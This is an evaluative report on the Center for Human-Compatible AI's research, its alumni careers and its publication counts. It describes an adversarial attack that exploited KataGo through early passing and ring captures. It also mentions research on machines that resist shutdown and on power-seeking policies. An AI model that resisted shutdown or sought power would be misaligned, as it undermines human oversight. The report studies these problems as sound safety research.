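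CHAI conceded the point in its 2020 progress report. The concession is especially credible because donors were among the report's likely readers. Russell called the off-switch result a partial solution and wrote that a machine with the wrong prior could wrongly come to believe that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. He still thought the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem by clarifying which assumptions mattered. Andrew Critch and David Krueger also cited Carey's result in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a broad survey of risks that led CHAI toward studying interacting AI systems.

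In inverse reward design, a 2017 method from CHAI, the machine treats the objective its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted. That evidence is reliable mainly in the situations they had in mind, so the machine is cautious in unfamiliar ones. Two later papers studied machines that have a wrong model of how people behave or a list of possible goals that omits the real one. Russell described such errors as "somewhat inevitable" when machines learn from people's physical behavior.

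### The attack on superhuman Go programs

CHAI's most striking experimental result was in the board game Go and had little to do with assistance games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level.

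KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so it learned to exploit its opponent rather than imitate it. When planning a move, it could check how the copy would respond, but it had no access to KataGo's internal settings. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

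The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead. It worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, choosing its moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Because this result might have been only a quirk of the rules, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker. The new attacker exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. When the patched KataGo played without search, the attacker won all 1,048 test games. When KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker still won 95.7 percent of games. Even with 10 million steps,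 the unpatched version lost 72 percent of its games.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, so it must have won by exploiting a specific weakness in its opponent. The same attack beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The experiment is strong evidence that a system can be excellent on average and still fail badly against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. It doesn't show how easily someone could attack a system without a copy of it to practice on, but the attack's success against other programs suggests that a copy of a similar system may be enough.

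KataGo's developer then added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. Some of the defenses protected KataGo against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

| Defense | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 91% with 512 steps of search |
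| Training on more examples, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 56% with 65,536 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A ring with a small group inside | 42% with 65,536 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% with 512 steps |

The remaining defense replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The resulting program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. This ruled out the original type of network as the cause and left self-play training as a likely explanation. Training KataGo on examples of the attack helped somewhat. The ring attack had beaten the original KataGo 72 percent of the time, even when KataGo used 10 million steps of search. A new attacker beat the May 2024 version 56 percent of the time, though that version used far less search.

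CHAI shares credit for the original attack, which Russell described in 2023 as CHAI research. Of the 11 authors, five listed Berkeley as an affiliation and five listed FAR.AI, the independent nonprofit. Adam Gleave listed both, and his co-lead, Tony Wang, was at MIT. The 2024 study of defenses listed FAR.AI, MIT and the Montreal institute Mila, but not Berkeley.

CHAI had a stronger role in the earlier work that led to the Go attack. Gleave, Russell and colleagues had shown in a 2020 conference paper that a similar method could defeat simulated robots. Their co-author Cody Wild was a research engineer at CHAI, the kind of technical employee that centers are well placed to hire. The Go attack itself took a lot of computing, up to 14 percent of the amount used to train KataGo, or about 2,100 days on a single high-end graphics processor of the time. A department group with a large computing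 budget and several engineers could have done it, and FAR.AI's later work shows that an independent nonprofit could too.

### A theorem that moved from MIRI to CHAI

Andrew Critch began developing his theorem about cooperation between computer programs at a nonprofit and published it at CHAI. It builds on Löb's theorem, a 1950s result in mathematical logic about formal systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," it can also prove P.

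Two programs that can read each other's code will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem can be used to prove this, even though each program's decision depends on the other's. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate." If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. This implication can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and the programs do cooperate.

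The weak point is the claim that both programs will find the proof, because a real program has to stop searching at some point and the shortest proof might be too long for it to reach. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem with limits on the length of proofs, and showed that the programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough. The result matters because two AI systems built by rival companies or countries would also have limited computing time.

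According to Russell, researchers at MIRI had conjectured the result but found it hard to prove with the rigor that peer review required. Critch developed his proof at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

MIRI supplied the question and much of the mathematics, and CHAI gave Critch a place to finish the work. It isn't clear how much CHAI's colleagues or its university setting helped. Critch might have published the proof even if he had stayed at MIRI, since nonprofit researchers can also submit papers to journals. The only account of the move comes from CHAI, but CHAI gives MIRI a large share of the credit, which makes the account more believable.

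A department group could have hosted this work if a professor had been willing to support a logician after the doctorate. CHAI could support one more easily because it had donor money for researchers without professorships. The theorem is a good example of what such jobs can make possible, although much of the thinking came before Critch joined the center.

The result is a long way from practical use. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and no one can prove from their code whether they will cooperate. Critch's theorem shows that this kind of cooperation is possible between programs with limited resources, but not how to build it into neural networks.

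Critch also worked with Russell and Nishant Desai on machines that serve several people with different beliefs. Suppose two owners disagree about what will happen. Each expects to be right, so each would accept a smaller say if her predictions failed in return for a larger say if they came true. An efficient agreement therefore gives more weight over time to the owner who predicts better. The finding extended John Harsanyi's classic economic theorem on combining people's preferences. It also addressed a gap in the original assistance game, which had only one human.

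### Larger games and newer results

Russell wrote in 2022, as he had in 2020, that CHAI was in "only the first phase" of making its model practical. The size of the problem was a major obstacle. The paperclip example is small enough for a person to solve by hand, but a useful assistant has to consider an enormous number of things its user might want.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, made progress on this in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They created an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The machine helps a person build without being told which of more than 10^400 possible plans the person has in mind. AssistanceZero searches ahead much as KataGo does, using a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

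That tests usefulness much better than the simulated humans of 2016 did, though Minecraft is still simpler than ordinary life, and a finished building is easier to check than advice. The project needed software, computing and human participants as well as theory. CHAI was well suited to organize this, but two department groups working together might also have managed it.

In another project, from March 2025, CHAI researchers studied how a system can learn when to hand control to an expert. This resembles the off-switch problem because asking for help takes the expert's time, while not asking risks a mistake.

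Research on the off switch continued with *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models the human as sending a signal from which the machine estimates her preferences. The machine never disables the switch if she is perfectly rational. If her rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the machine to leave the switch alone. The paper advises against building AI systems on models that cannot represent their own uncertainty.

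*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the importance of teaching. Suppose a person has one of two goals, which the machine considers equally likely. Under her real goal, one action is best. Under the other, that action and one alternative tie for best. If she is perfectly rational but not trying to teach, she always takes that action under her real goal, but would take it only half the time under the other. After seeing it once, the machine should be only two-thirds confident of her real goal, and she cannot raise that figure by being more rational.

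A person can do better by choosing her action with the machine's interpretation in mind, as long as the machine takes this into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that, under certain conditions, this approach leads to an optimal solution of the full assistance game. A CHAI team that included Jaime Fernández Fisac had proposed the same kind of teaching years earlier, in a paper that won second place in a competition for new ideas at a 2017 robotics symposium. The 2026 result is some evidence that CHAI's early theory is still useful to researchers.

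### Whether assistance games shaped language models

Companies also train today's chatbots to do what people want, but this shared goal doesn't show that their methods came from assistance games. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers from a language model and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

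This resembles an assistance game in that a machine learns people's preferences from their choices. But in the usual version, the language model learns to maximize the second model's scores as if they were the right objective. It does not have to track how likely each possible set of preferences is, and the method does not treat the person giving feedback as a partner who chooses her answers to teach the machine.

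Russell wrote in 2020 that CHAI had shown that many problems studied by other AI safety groups could be understood as assistance games. This mathematical claim may well be right, but it is not evidence that CHAI influenced those groups, because researchers can describe a method as an assistance game even if its inventors never used the idea.

In 2023 Russell claimed more broadly that CHAI's work had "already set the stage for future generations of safer AI systems." He made the claim in a passage about regulation and did not name a developer that had used the center's methods.

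The timing also makes it less likely that CHAI's research had a large influence on early chatbots. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CHAI still considered its model at an early stage of practical development. Three years later, *AssistanceZero* presented assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which suggests that companies were not already using them under another name.

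If a developer reported in its own paper that it had based part of its training on an assistance game, that would be good evidence of influence. A citation in a list of related work would show only that the developer knew about the idea. Without such a report, the claim that assistance games shaped the training of language models remains unproven.

The influence of CHAI's main papers on teaching is easier to support. The 2020 edition of Russell's textbook covers most of their technical material, and Russell says almost 1,500 universities use the book. Many future AI developers will therefore have had a chance to learn about assistance games as students. It is less clear how much of this is due to the center, since Russell had co-written three editions before CHAI existed and would probably have included his own ideas in the fourth anyway.

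## Where the people a center trained went

Most of CHAI's former doctoral students and postdocs have stayed in research. Of the 21 in the table below, six became professors, eight took research jobs at companies and five work for nonprofits. The other two are Thomas Krendl Gilbert, chief executive of Hortus AI, and Paria Rashidinejad, who stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc.

The first jobs come mostly from Russell's three progress reports, and the latest posts from CHAI's staff page as of September 2026. The dates cover each person's whole doctorate or postdoc, even though some students joined CHAI late in their studies.

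| Person | Role at Berkeley | First known job | Post on CHAI's 2026 page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Doctorate, 2012–2017 | Stanford, professor | Same |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctorate, 2013–2018 | Waymo, researcher | Princeton, professor |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctorate, 2013–2020 | Facebook, researcher (planned) | MIT, professor |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Oregon State, professor | Same |
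| Erdem Bıyık | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | University of Southern California, professor | Same |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctorate, finished by 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, professor | Not among the alumni |
| Rohin Shah | Doctorate, 2014–2020 | DeepMind | Same |
| Michael Dennis | Doctorate, 2016–2023 | DeepMind | Same |
| Scott Emmons | Doctorate, dates not given | Google DeepMind | Same |
| Alex Turner | Research fellow, 2022–2023 | Google DeepMind | Same |
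| Olivia Watkins | Doctorate, 2019–2024 | OpenAI | Same |
| Sam Toyer | Doctorate, 2018–2024 | OpenAI | Same |
| Smitha Milli | Doctorate, 2017–2022 | Postdoc | Meta, researcher |
| Thanard Kurutach | Doctorate, 2016–2020 | Cruise, researcher | Same |
| Adam Gleave | Doctorate, 2017–2023 | FAR.AI, founder | Same |
| Vael Gates | Doctorate, 2016–2021 | Stanford, postdoc | FAR.AI, head of community |
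| Dan Hendrycks | Doctorate, 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety, director | Same |
| Lawrence Chan | Doctoral student, dates unclear | Redwood Research | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Daniel Filan | Doctorate, dates not given | MATS, research manager | Same |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Doctorate, 2015–2021 | Cornell Tech, postdoc | Hortus AI, chief executive |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Doctorate, finished by 2023 | Berkeley, postdoc | Same |

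Google DeepMind employs four of the eight company researchers. Jobs at technology companies can differ widely in how much they relate to alignment. Shah works on technical safety for highly capable AI, Turner is on DeepMind's scalable alignment team, and Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. Kurutach went to Cruise, a self-driving-car company, and Milli studies how ranking algorithms affect the people who use them.

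At least one of CHAI's founding professors also took a job in industry. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, while the center was getting started. CHAI's biographies of the other founders list no industry job since then, but several of those biographies are too old to include a recent move.

First jobs are a poor guide to later careers. Fisac spent a year at Waymo, a self-driving-car company, before he went to Princeton, and Hadfield-Menell planned a year at Facebook before MIT, so counting only first jobs would give four professors instead of six. Gates, Gilbert and Milli went the other way, from postdocs to jobs outside universities.

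### Who is missing from the list

The table probably includes most of CHAI's early students. Russell counted roughly 25 doctoral students in September 2020. About 14 people in the table were studying at Berkeley then, and seven students on the 2026 page had started by that autumn, for a total of about 21. The true difference between this total and Russell's count may be smaller, because his figure may include students at Michigan and Cornell.

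Recent graduates are more likely to be missing. Two students whom CHAI lists as current started in autumn 2019, so they would be entering their eighth year. One or both have probably left, and nobody has updated the page.

Some of the omissions were plainly not meant to hide failure. Bajcsy is missing from the alumni section even though Russell reported her Carnegie Mellon professorship in 2023, and CHAI lists Emmons as an affiliate. But the records favor people who did well. Russell introduced his 2020 list as students who had accepted "top-tier and influential positions," and none of his reports describes anyone who left without a degree or struggled to find work.

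The counts in the reports are also imprecise. In 2022 Russell wrote that six students had completed their doctorates and found positions, but one of the six, Mohan, who went to Oregon State, was a postdoc who already had a doctorate from UCLA.

### How much credit belongs to the center

Sadigh's case shows how broadly a center can define its alumni. She started her doctorate in the laboratory of another Berkeley professor, Shankar Sastry, four years before CHAI opened, and came into contact with the center by working with Dragan. Russell's list covered students who had received significant training from CHAI or its professors, so she qualified, but she would very likely have become a professor without the center.

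Hadfield-Menell and Fisac also began their doctorates before CHAI existed. Mohan and Bıyık came to Berkeley with doctorates from elsewhere, and Bıyık earned his at Stanford under Sadigh. So only Bajcsy, of the six professors, could have done her whole doctorate while the center was open. CHAI may still have influenced what the others study, but it did not recruit them as doctoral students.

Shah's change of subject is better evidence of CHAI's influence than any job title. He spent his first years at Berkeley working on programming languages and joined CHAI in the autumn of 2017, but according to his biography, he switched because he was already convinced that safe AI was important. CHAI gave him advisers and colleagues for his new work, which was probably valuable because a student who changes subject halfway through a doctorate can easily end up without a supervisor.

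The change began for Fisac with a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016. The center didn't open until that August, so the two professors deserve the credit for his initial interest.

Self-selection also affects where students end up. Someone who wins a place to study AI at Berkeley will usually have good offers five years later, whichever group she joins. A fair test would compare the share of CHAI's students working on alignment a decade later with the share among other students who entered the same program in the same years with similar interests. CHAI's reports contain no such comparison, so the table is better evidence of where its people went than of the center's effect on them.

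### From CHAI to a department group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell's move to MIT is the clearest example of a center helping to start an alignment group at another university. Russell wrote in 2020 that, as far as CHAI knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first professor hired by a major university whose job talk (the research lecture a candidate gives to the hiring department) focused on the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's approach to them. If Russell was right, MIT was willing to create a long-term post for someone who presented alignment as his main subject. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of acceptance when it funded CHAI.

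He started the job in July 2021 and published his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, the next month. CHAI announced the thesis along with new jobs for three other former members and a master's course for a fourth. The title refers to a problem from economics, in which one person delegates a task to another who may have different goals.

This path is attractive to donors because a university can pay a professor for decades, while CHAI could have supported Hadfield-Menell for at most about five years, from its opening until he left. He can also supervise his own doctoral students.

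People and ideas still move between the two groups. Julian Yocum earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him. As a CHAI intern, he studied how AI agents negotiate contracts in Minecraft. Hadfield-Menell and CHAI's Justin Svegliato jointly supervised that work, and Yocum began a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. Hadfield-Menell has also kept writing papers with Russell and Dragan, including one in 2022 on recommender systems that change what their users want. The center therefore gained a collaborator and a source of students, but the two groups' work also became harder to separate.

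It is too early to judge the MIT group by its doctoral graduates, because a student who joined in the autumn of 2021 and took five years would have finished only in 2026. MIT might also have hired Hadfield-Menell without CHAI. He started his doctorate in 2013, and he and his advisers published the first assistance-game paper before the center opened. CHAI more plausibly helped by giving him several years of colleagues and funding to turn that paper into a research program.

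### From CHAI to FAR.AI

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), which let researchers hire people their universities could not easily hire. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* named four leaders: Ethan Perez, Claudia Shi and two CHAI doctoral students, Gleave and Emmons. They had noticed that many academics wanted more collaborators but had no good way to recruit them. They also wanted to offer a "stepping stone" to talented people who hoped to work on AI safety.

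At first, FAR did for several research groups much of what BERI did for CHAI. It looked for two or three research engineers, at $50 to $100 an hour, and for people to help researchers explain their work.

In July 2022, FAR was a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that provides a legal home for projects without one of their own, according to the job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022). This meant FAR could not yet hire anyone directly, so the operations manager would start as a contractor and might become an employee once FAR was independent. FAR expected the job to last at least 12 months, and probably longer if it kept growing and raised enough money.

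Few doctoral students get as much practice at running a research team as Gleave had at CHAI. The center's doctoral students choose and supervise interns, and Russell reported in 2020 that they found this useful for learning to manage people. CHAI lists at least eight former interns who worked with Gleave, on subjects such as how to interpret what a machine has learned about people's goals.

But FAR was never purely a product of CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $425,800 for salaries and equipment for research on misaligned language models. Open Philanthropy named Perez, who is not on CHAI's list, as the leader of the research, and he planned to hire and supervise four engineers. At FAR's advertised rates, a full-time engineer would cost between $104,000 and $208,000 a year, so the grant would have paid all four for roughly six months to a year.

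FAR.AI then grew much larger than CHAI. In 2025 it secured more than $30 million, over one and a half times all known donations to CHAI since 2016, though some of that money may cover several years. CHAI's largest funder also supports FAR.AI, so a center can help create an organization that later competes with it for money and staff. A donor who cares about the total amount of alignment research may not mind this, but it makes a center look less successful to anyone who counts only the work done inside it.

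CHAI's alumni also include Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, so two of the five alumni at nonprofits lead their organizations. At FAR.AI, Gleave had more freedom to hire engineers than a new professor usually has. But he has to keep raising money for the whole organization, including his own salary, while MIT pays Hadfield-Menell's.

### Workshops, applicants and interns

A center can also bring people into the field without employing them or awarding them a degree. CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. The pandemic moved the 2020 workshop online, which made it easier to attend. Over 150 people from more than 100 institutions joined the next one, also online.

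CHAI planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth workshop, a four-day retreat on the California coast in June 2026, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). That is more than eight times the number who attended the first, though some of those invited may not attend. Interest in AI safety has also grown enormously since 2017, so a larger workshop doesn't by itself show that CHAI became better at recruiting.

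Admission has become somewhat more open. Russell described the early guest lists as "highly curated," with names coming from past participants. Choosing guests this way makes for good discussions but tends to bring in people already known in the field. In 2026, researchers could submit a poster on any topic relevant to AI safety, and CHAI guaranteed a place for one presenter of each poster it accepted.

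Russell reported that a little over half of the 2020 participants had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That would be about 75 people if all 150 answered the question, but he gave no response rate, and people who enjoy a workshop are more likely to fill in its survey. He also gave no examples of the changes, and a "significant" change could be anything from a new career to an extra section in a paper.

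The evidence from applicants is similarly suggestive. By 2020, the admissions committee for the Berkeley AI Research Lab had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI in their statements. However, the committee included several CHAI professors, who had reason to notice such applications, and Russell did not say how many there were. In autumn 2020, a record six new doctoral students joined the center to study with Russell and Dragan. Some of these applicants would have applied to Berkeley to work with Russell even without the center.

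Internships offer firmer evidence because named people can be traced from one stage to the next. Four of the 21 graduate students listed on CHAI's 2026 page, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Michelle Li and Yocum, had been CHAI interns. Turner interned at CHAI during his doctorate at Oregon State, returned as a research fellow and then joined DeepMind. For these people the internship was at least a step toward a longer stay, and it let CHAI see their work before taking them on.

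Credit for training a researcher is hard to divide. Neel Nanda was a CHAI intern who worked with Filan on understanding how neural networks work internally. According to his biography, he spent a year at several alignment groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. Each could fairly list him among the people it helped train.

### Comparison with a short training program

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety that lasts months and does not award degrees. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes cohorts of about 120 fellows working with about 100 mentors, so one cohort has nearly six times as many people as the whole table of CHAI alumni.

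A doctorate takes much longer, so it is fairer to compare total time in training. At five years each, the 18 doctoral students in the table account for about 90 years of training. If a MATS fellowship lasts three months, a cohort of 120 accounts for 30 years. MATS would train more than six times as many people in a third of the total training time, but each fellow would get a twentieth as much training as a doctoral student.

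The two organizations also collect different evidence. CHAI lists people and their jobs, while MATS asks its alumni what they did next and how the program affected them. The 2025 MATS survey covered cohorts going back to the first but had only 123 respondents, about the number of fellows in one recent cohort. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their opinions about MATS's influence are subjective. CHAI's list is also biased toward successful people, but it doesn't include a warning about this.

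In an earlier survey, 54 percent of alumni had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, according to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. This is a much weaker outcome than having a job, so it can't be compared with the 21 CHAI alumni with known positions. Some of the other 46 percent may not have applied for any job.

Alumni of both programs have founded organizations. In the earlier survey, 16 people, a fifth of respondents, reported a further result that they considered important. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* notes that several of them had started research organizations, but this category also included volunteer work, so fewer than a fifth of respondents were founders.

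MATS is more open about results that its donors may not like. In its analysis, it identified alumni who were working on making AI more capable, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. CHAI does not sort its alumni this way. For example, its page lists Watkins only as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, a title that could cover safety research or almost any other technical work.

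Centers and short fellowships probably differ most in whether the people they train become professors. A research university normally expects a new computer science professor to have a doctorate, so a short fellowship cannot replace the years that Hadfield-Menell or Bajcsy spent at Berkeley. But a fellowship can help someone who already has research skills move into alignment much faster, and they lose far less time if they turn out not to like the work.

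MATS also relies on people trained at universities. Filan helps manage its research, and Owain Evans, a CHAI affiliate with a doctorate from MIT, is one of its mentors. A donor who funded more short fellowships instead of doctoral students could therefore cause a shortage of experienced mentors several years later.

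## How publication counts compare centers, department groups and nonprofits

CHAI counted 54 papers by its researchers in the 18 months to December 2021, or 36 a year. Its student researchers published 32 in the year to April 2023. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant averaged about $2.4 million a year, or about $66,000 a paper for the first period and $75,000 for the second.

Each of these sums is close to a year's minimum pay for one Berkeley postdoc, but a machine learning paper often takes several people many months. The papers look cheap because the grant paid for only part of the work and CHAI's count includes many papers that belong at least as much to other groups. The count for the second period covers only students, so the higher figure does not mean that CHAI became less productive.

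### Why the cost per paper misleads

Universities paid the professors who supervised the research, and other funders paid some of the remaining costs. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 grants*, for example, lists support for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. If each of the nine investigators also received $200,000 a year in federal grants, the cost of a paper in the first period would rise to about $116,000.

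The smaller launch grant covered the first six months of the 18-month period, before the 2021 grant began. Using the launch grant's average for those months lowers the cost to about $55,000. This figure is still approximate, because researchers often do the work for a paper a year or more before it appears.

The grant paid for more than papers. Russell reported 13 podcast episodes and five newsletters for the same 18 months, and the center held its annual workshop. If a third of the money went to training, events and outreach, the papers cost about $44,000 each.

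A larger problem is deciding which papers are CHAI's. Russell's report lists 25 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences, not counting workshops. Russell was an author of nine, Pieter Abbeel of seven, Anca Dragan of five and Jacob Steinhardt of two, with some overlap. All four are Berkeley professors with their own students, so much of this work could have come from their department groups even if CHAI had never existed.

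The best-known paper on the list is probably *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers later used widely to compare language models. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with six colleagues, including Steinhardt and Dawn Song. CHAI could list it because Hendrycks was one of its students, but the work came largely from Steinhardt's group. The report lists three more papers by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Song, two of them about image-recognition systems that fail on unusual pictures.

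Some listed papers came from other universities. Two of the three papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, were by Siddharth Srivastava, a CHAI affiliate at Arizona State University, and one of them had two co-authors at the same university. An affiliate's paper may have benefited from conversations at CHAI, but the center's grant probably paid for little of it.

Papers that cross these boundaries are better evidence of the center's contribution. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a 2021 NeurIPS paper, argued that many goals give a machine a reason to gain power. Its authors included Andrew Critch of CHAI, former CHAI student Rohin Shah and former CHAI intern Alex Turner. An ordinary department group would have been less likely to bring them together.

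The following table recalculates the cost per paper for the first period. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Papers a year | Money a year | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's count and the 2021 grant | 36 | $2.4 million | $66,000 |
| Launch grant's average for the first six months | 36 | $2.0 million | $55,000 |
| A third of the grant spent on other activities | 36 | $1.6 million | $44,000 |
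| Another $1.8 million a year in federal grants | 36 | $4.2 million | $116,000 |
| Without 13 papers co-written by Dragan or Steinhardt | 27 | $2.4 million | $87,000 |
| Half the papers would have appeared anyway | 18 | $2.4 million | $133,000 |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, even though none of the assumptions is extreme. The last row comes closest to what a donor wants to know because it counts only added output, but the share of one half is a guess.

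CHAI's lists also contain duplicates. A paper by Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues on learning from recorded data appears in the 2022 report as a preprint and again as a NeurIPS paper, and in the 2023 report as a journal article. The 2023 report lists the paper on the attack on Go programs twice. It is unclear whether CHAI counted such papers once or several times in its totals.

The figure of 32 student papers is hard to check. Russell lists 11 papers under the heading for graduate students, and the total is still below 20 after adding the papers in his own section that have a CHAI student as a coauthor. The conference papers include *The Expertise Problem*, which won a prize at a NeurIPS workshop, where reviewing is usually lighter than at the main conference.

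### What outside counts found

To help donors assess safety organizations, Riedel and Deibel collected about 360 pieces of formal research from 2016 to 2020 in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The database covers 17 organizations, including CHAI, MIRI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. It includes books, theses and preprints as well as peer-reviewed papers.

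The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* applies a stricter test for inclusion than CHAI does. It includes a paper only if concern about transformative AI motivated the work, and excludes one that researchers would probably have written anyway. Some of CHAI's most visible papers barely meet this standard. In a discussion of the database, one of its compilers called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and said they would leave out the one under discussion if they were classifying it again.

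Riedel and Deibel name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety research. This is the best independent evidence that CHAI was a major producer in its first years. MIRI is older than all four but is not among them, which suggests it produced less formal technical research. It may not have done less research overall, because much of its work appeared in other forms.

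The 17 organizations together produced 73 formal technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, although the database was probably missing some from 2020. CHAI's own rate of 36 papers a year would be about half of the 2019 total. That is hard to believe because the group includes three other large contributors, so the database probably excluded many papers of the kind CHAI counts as its own.

A newer count, from 2026, used a language model to classify every main-conference paper at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts. A full-text search linked about 600 of these to a safety organization or funder on a prepared list.

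The 2026 count credits each paper to the organization that seems to have led it. The training program MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. CHAI is not in the top three, so the count credits it with at most 42 papers in more than seven years. Yet CHAI's own list has 25 papers at the same conferences in 18 months.

The yearly totals help explain the gap. The 2026 count includes only 31 safety papers worldwide at these conferences in 2021. CHAI's report lists 17 for that year, which would be more than half. It is much more likely that the language model did not classify many of the 17 as safety research. One of them, *SUNRISE*, combines several learning programs to get better results, and another, *MADE*, studies how a program explores unfamiliar situations. The language model could also have missed relevant papers whose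 abstracts did not mention safety.

None of these counts measures the same thing:

| Count | Period | What it includes | Safety papers | How it divides credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | 2016–2020 | Formal research from 17 safety organizations | About 360 | Equally among organizations |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | Research on generative AI from five companies and six universities | 1,178 | By each institution's share of the authors |
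| 2026 conference count | 2019–2026 | Main papers at three conferences | 2,328 | To one lead organization |

The count in the middle row comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). They studied generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, and compared leading companies with universities including Berkeley. They searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer," so they would have missed much of CHAI's work on robots and games.

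Strauss and colleagues also give no separate figure for CHAI. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors, they credit Berkeley as a whole with 421 generative AI papers, most of them not about safety. Across the six universities, 12 percent of the papers were about safety and reliability. If Berkeley matched this average, it would have produced the equivalent of about 51 such papers in more than five years. CHAI alone reported 54 papers on all subjects in 18 months.

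### How the attribution rule changes the ranking

Google DeepMind ranks behind MATS and Mila only when each paper is credited to a single lead organization. If every organization with an author on a paper gets credit, Google DeepMind leads the 2026 count with 107 papers, while OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. At least 65 of the papers Google DeepMind contributed to therefore had a different lead organization.

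The lead-organization rule favors training programs. MATS can get credit for a paper in the 2026 count even if the program appears only in the acknowledgments, while a company has to lead the work. Mila also got credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. A university center might get credit in the same way, but only if the authors name it. On the Go paper, CHAI's researchers gave Berkeley as their affiliation, and a search for the center's name could miss papers like that. The 2026 count is thought to have missed about 10 percent of affiliations.

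Five of the Go paper's 11 authors listed Berkeley and five listed FAR.AI, with Gleave in both groups, so the paper can be worth very different amounts to the two organizations:

| Attribution rule | Credit to Berkeley | Credit to FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every organization an author lists | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split, if the count tracks only these two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of authors, with Gleave counted at Berkeley | 0.45 | 0.36 |
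| One lead organization | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Giving each organization full credit for a paper is a reasonable way to measure how much research it took part in, but adding up several organizations' totals then counts some papers more than once. Splitting credit by author avoids this, but treats a person who ran one experiment as equal to the person who led the project. Riedel and Deibel split credit equally among organizations and acknowledged that the organizations' real contributions were unlikely to be equal.

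They linked a paper to an organization if an author worked there or if the paper acknowledged the organization's funding. The off-switch paper would count for CHAI under either test. A donor should be careful with papers linked to a center only through funding, since a small travel grant and a doctoral student's full salary can look alike in an acknowledgment.

Computing raises the same difficulty. The Center for AI Safety reported in November 2023 that researchers had produced 32 papers using the free computing cluster it had opened that February. That equals CHAI's student count for a full year, but the cluster had around 200 users, many of whom presumably worked elsewhere. Counting the 32 papers as the nonprofit's own research would exaggerate its role, while leaving them out would omit one of its main contributions.

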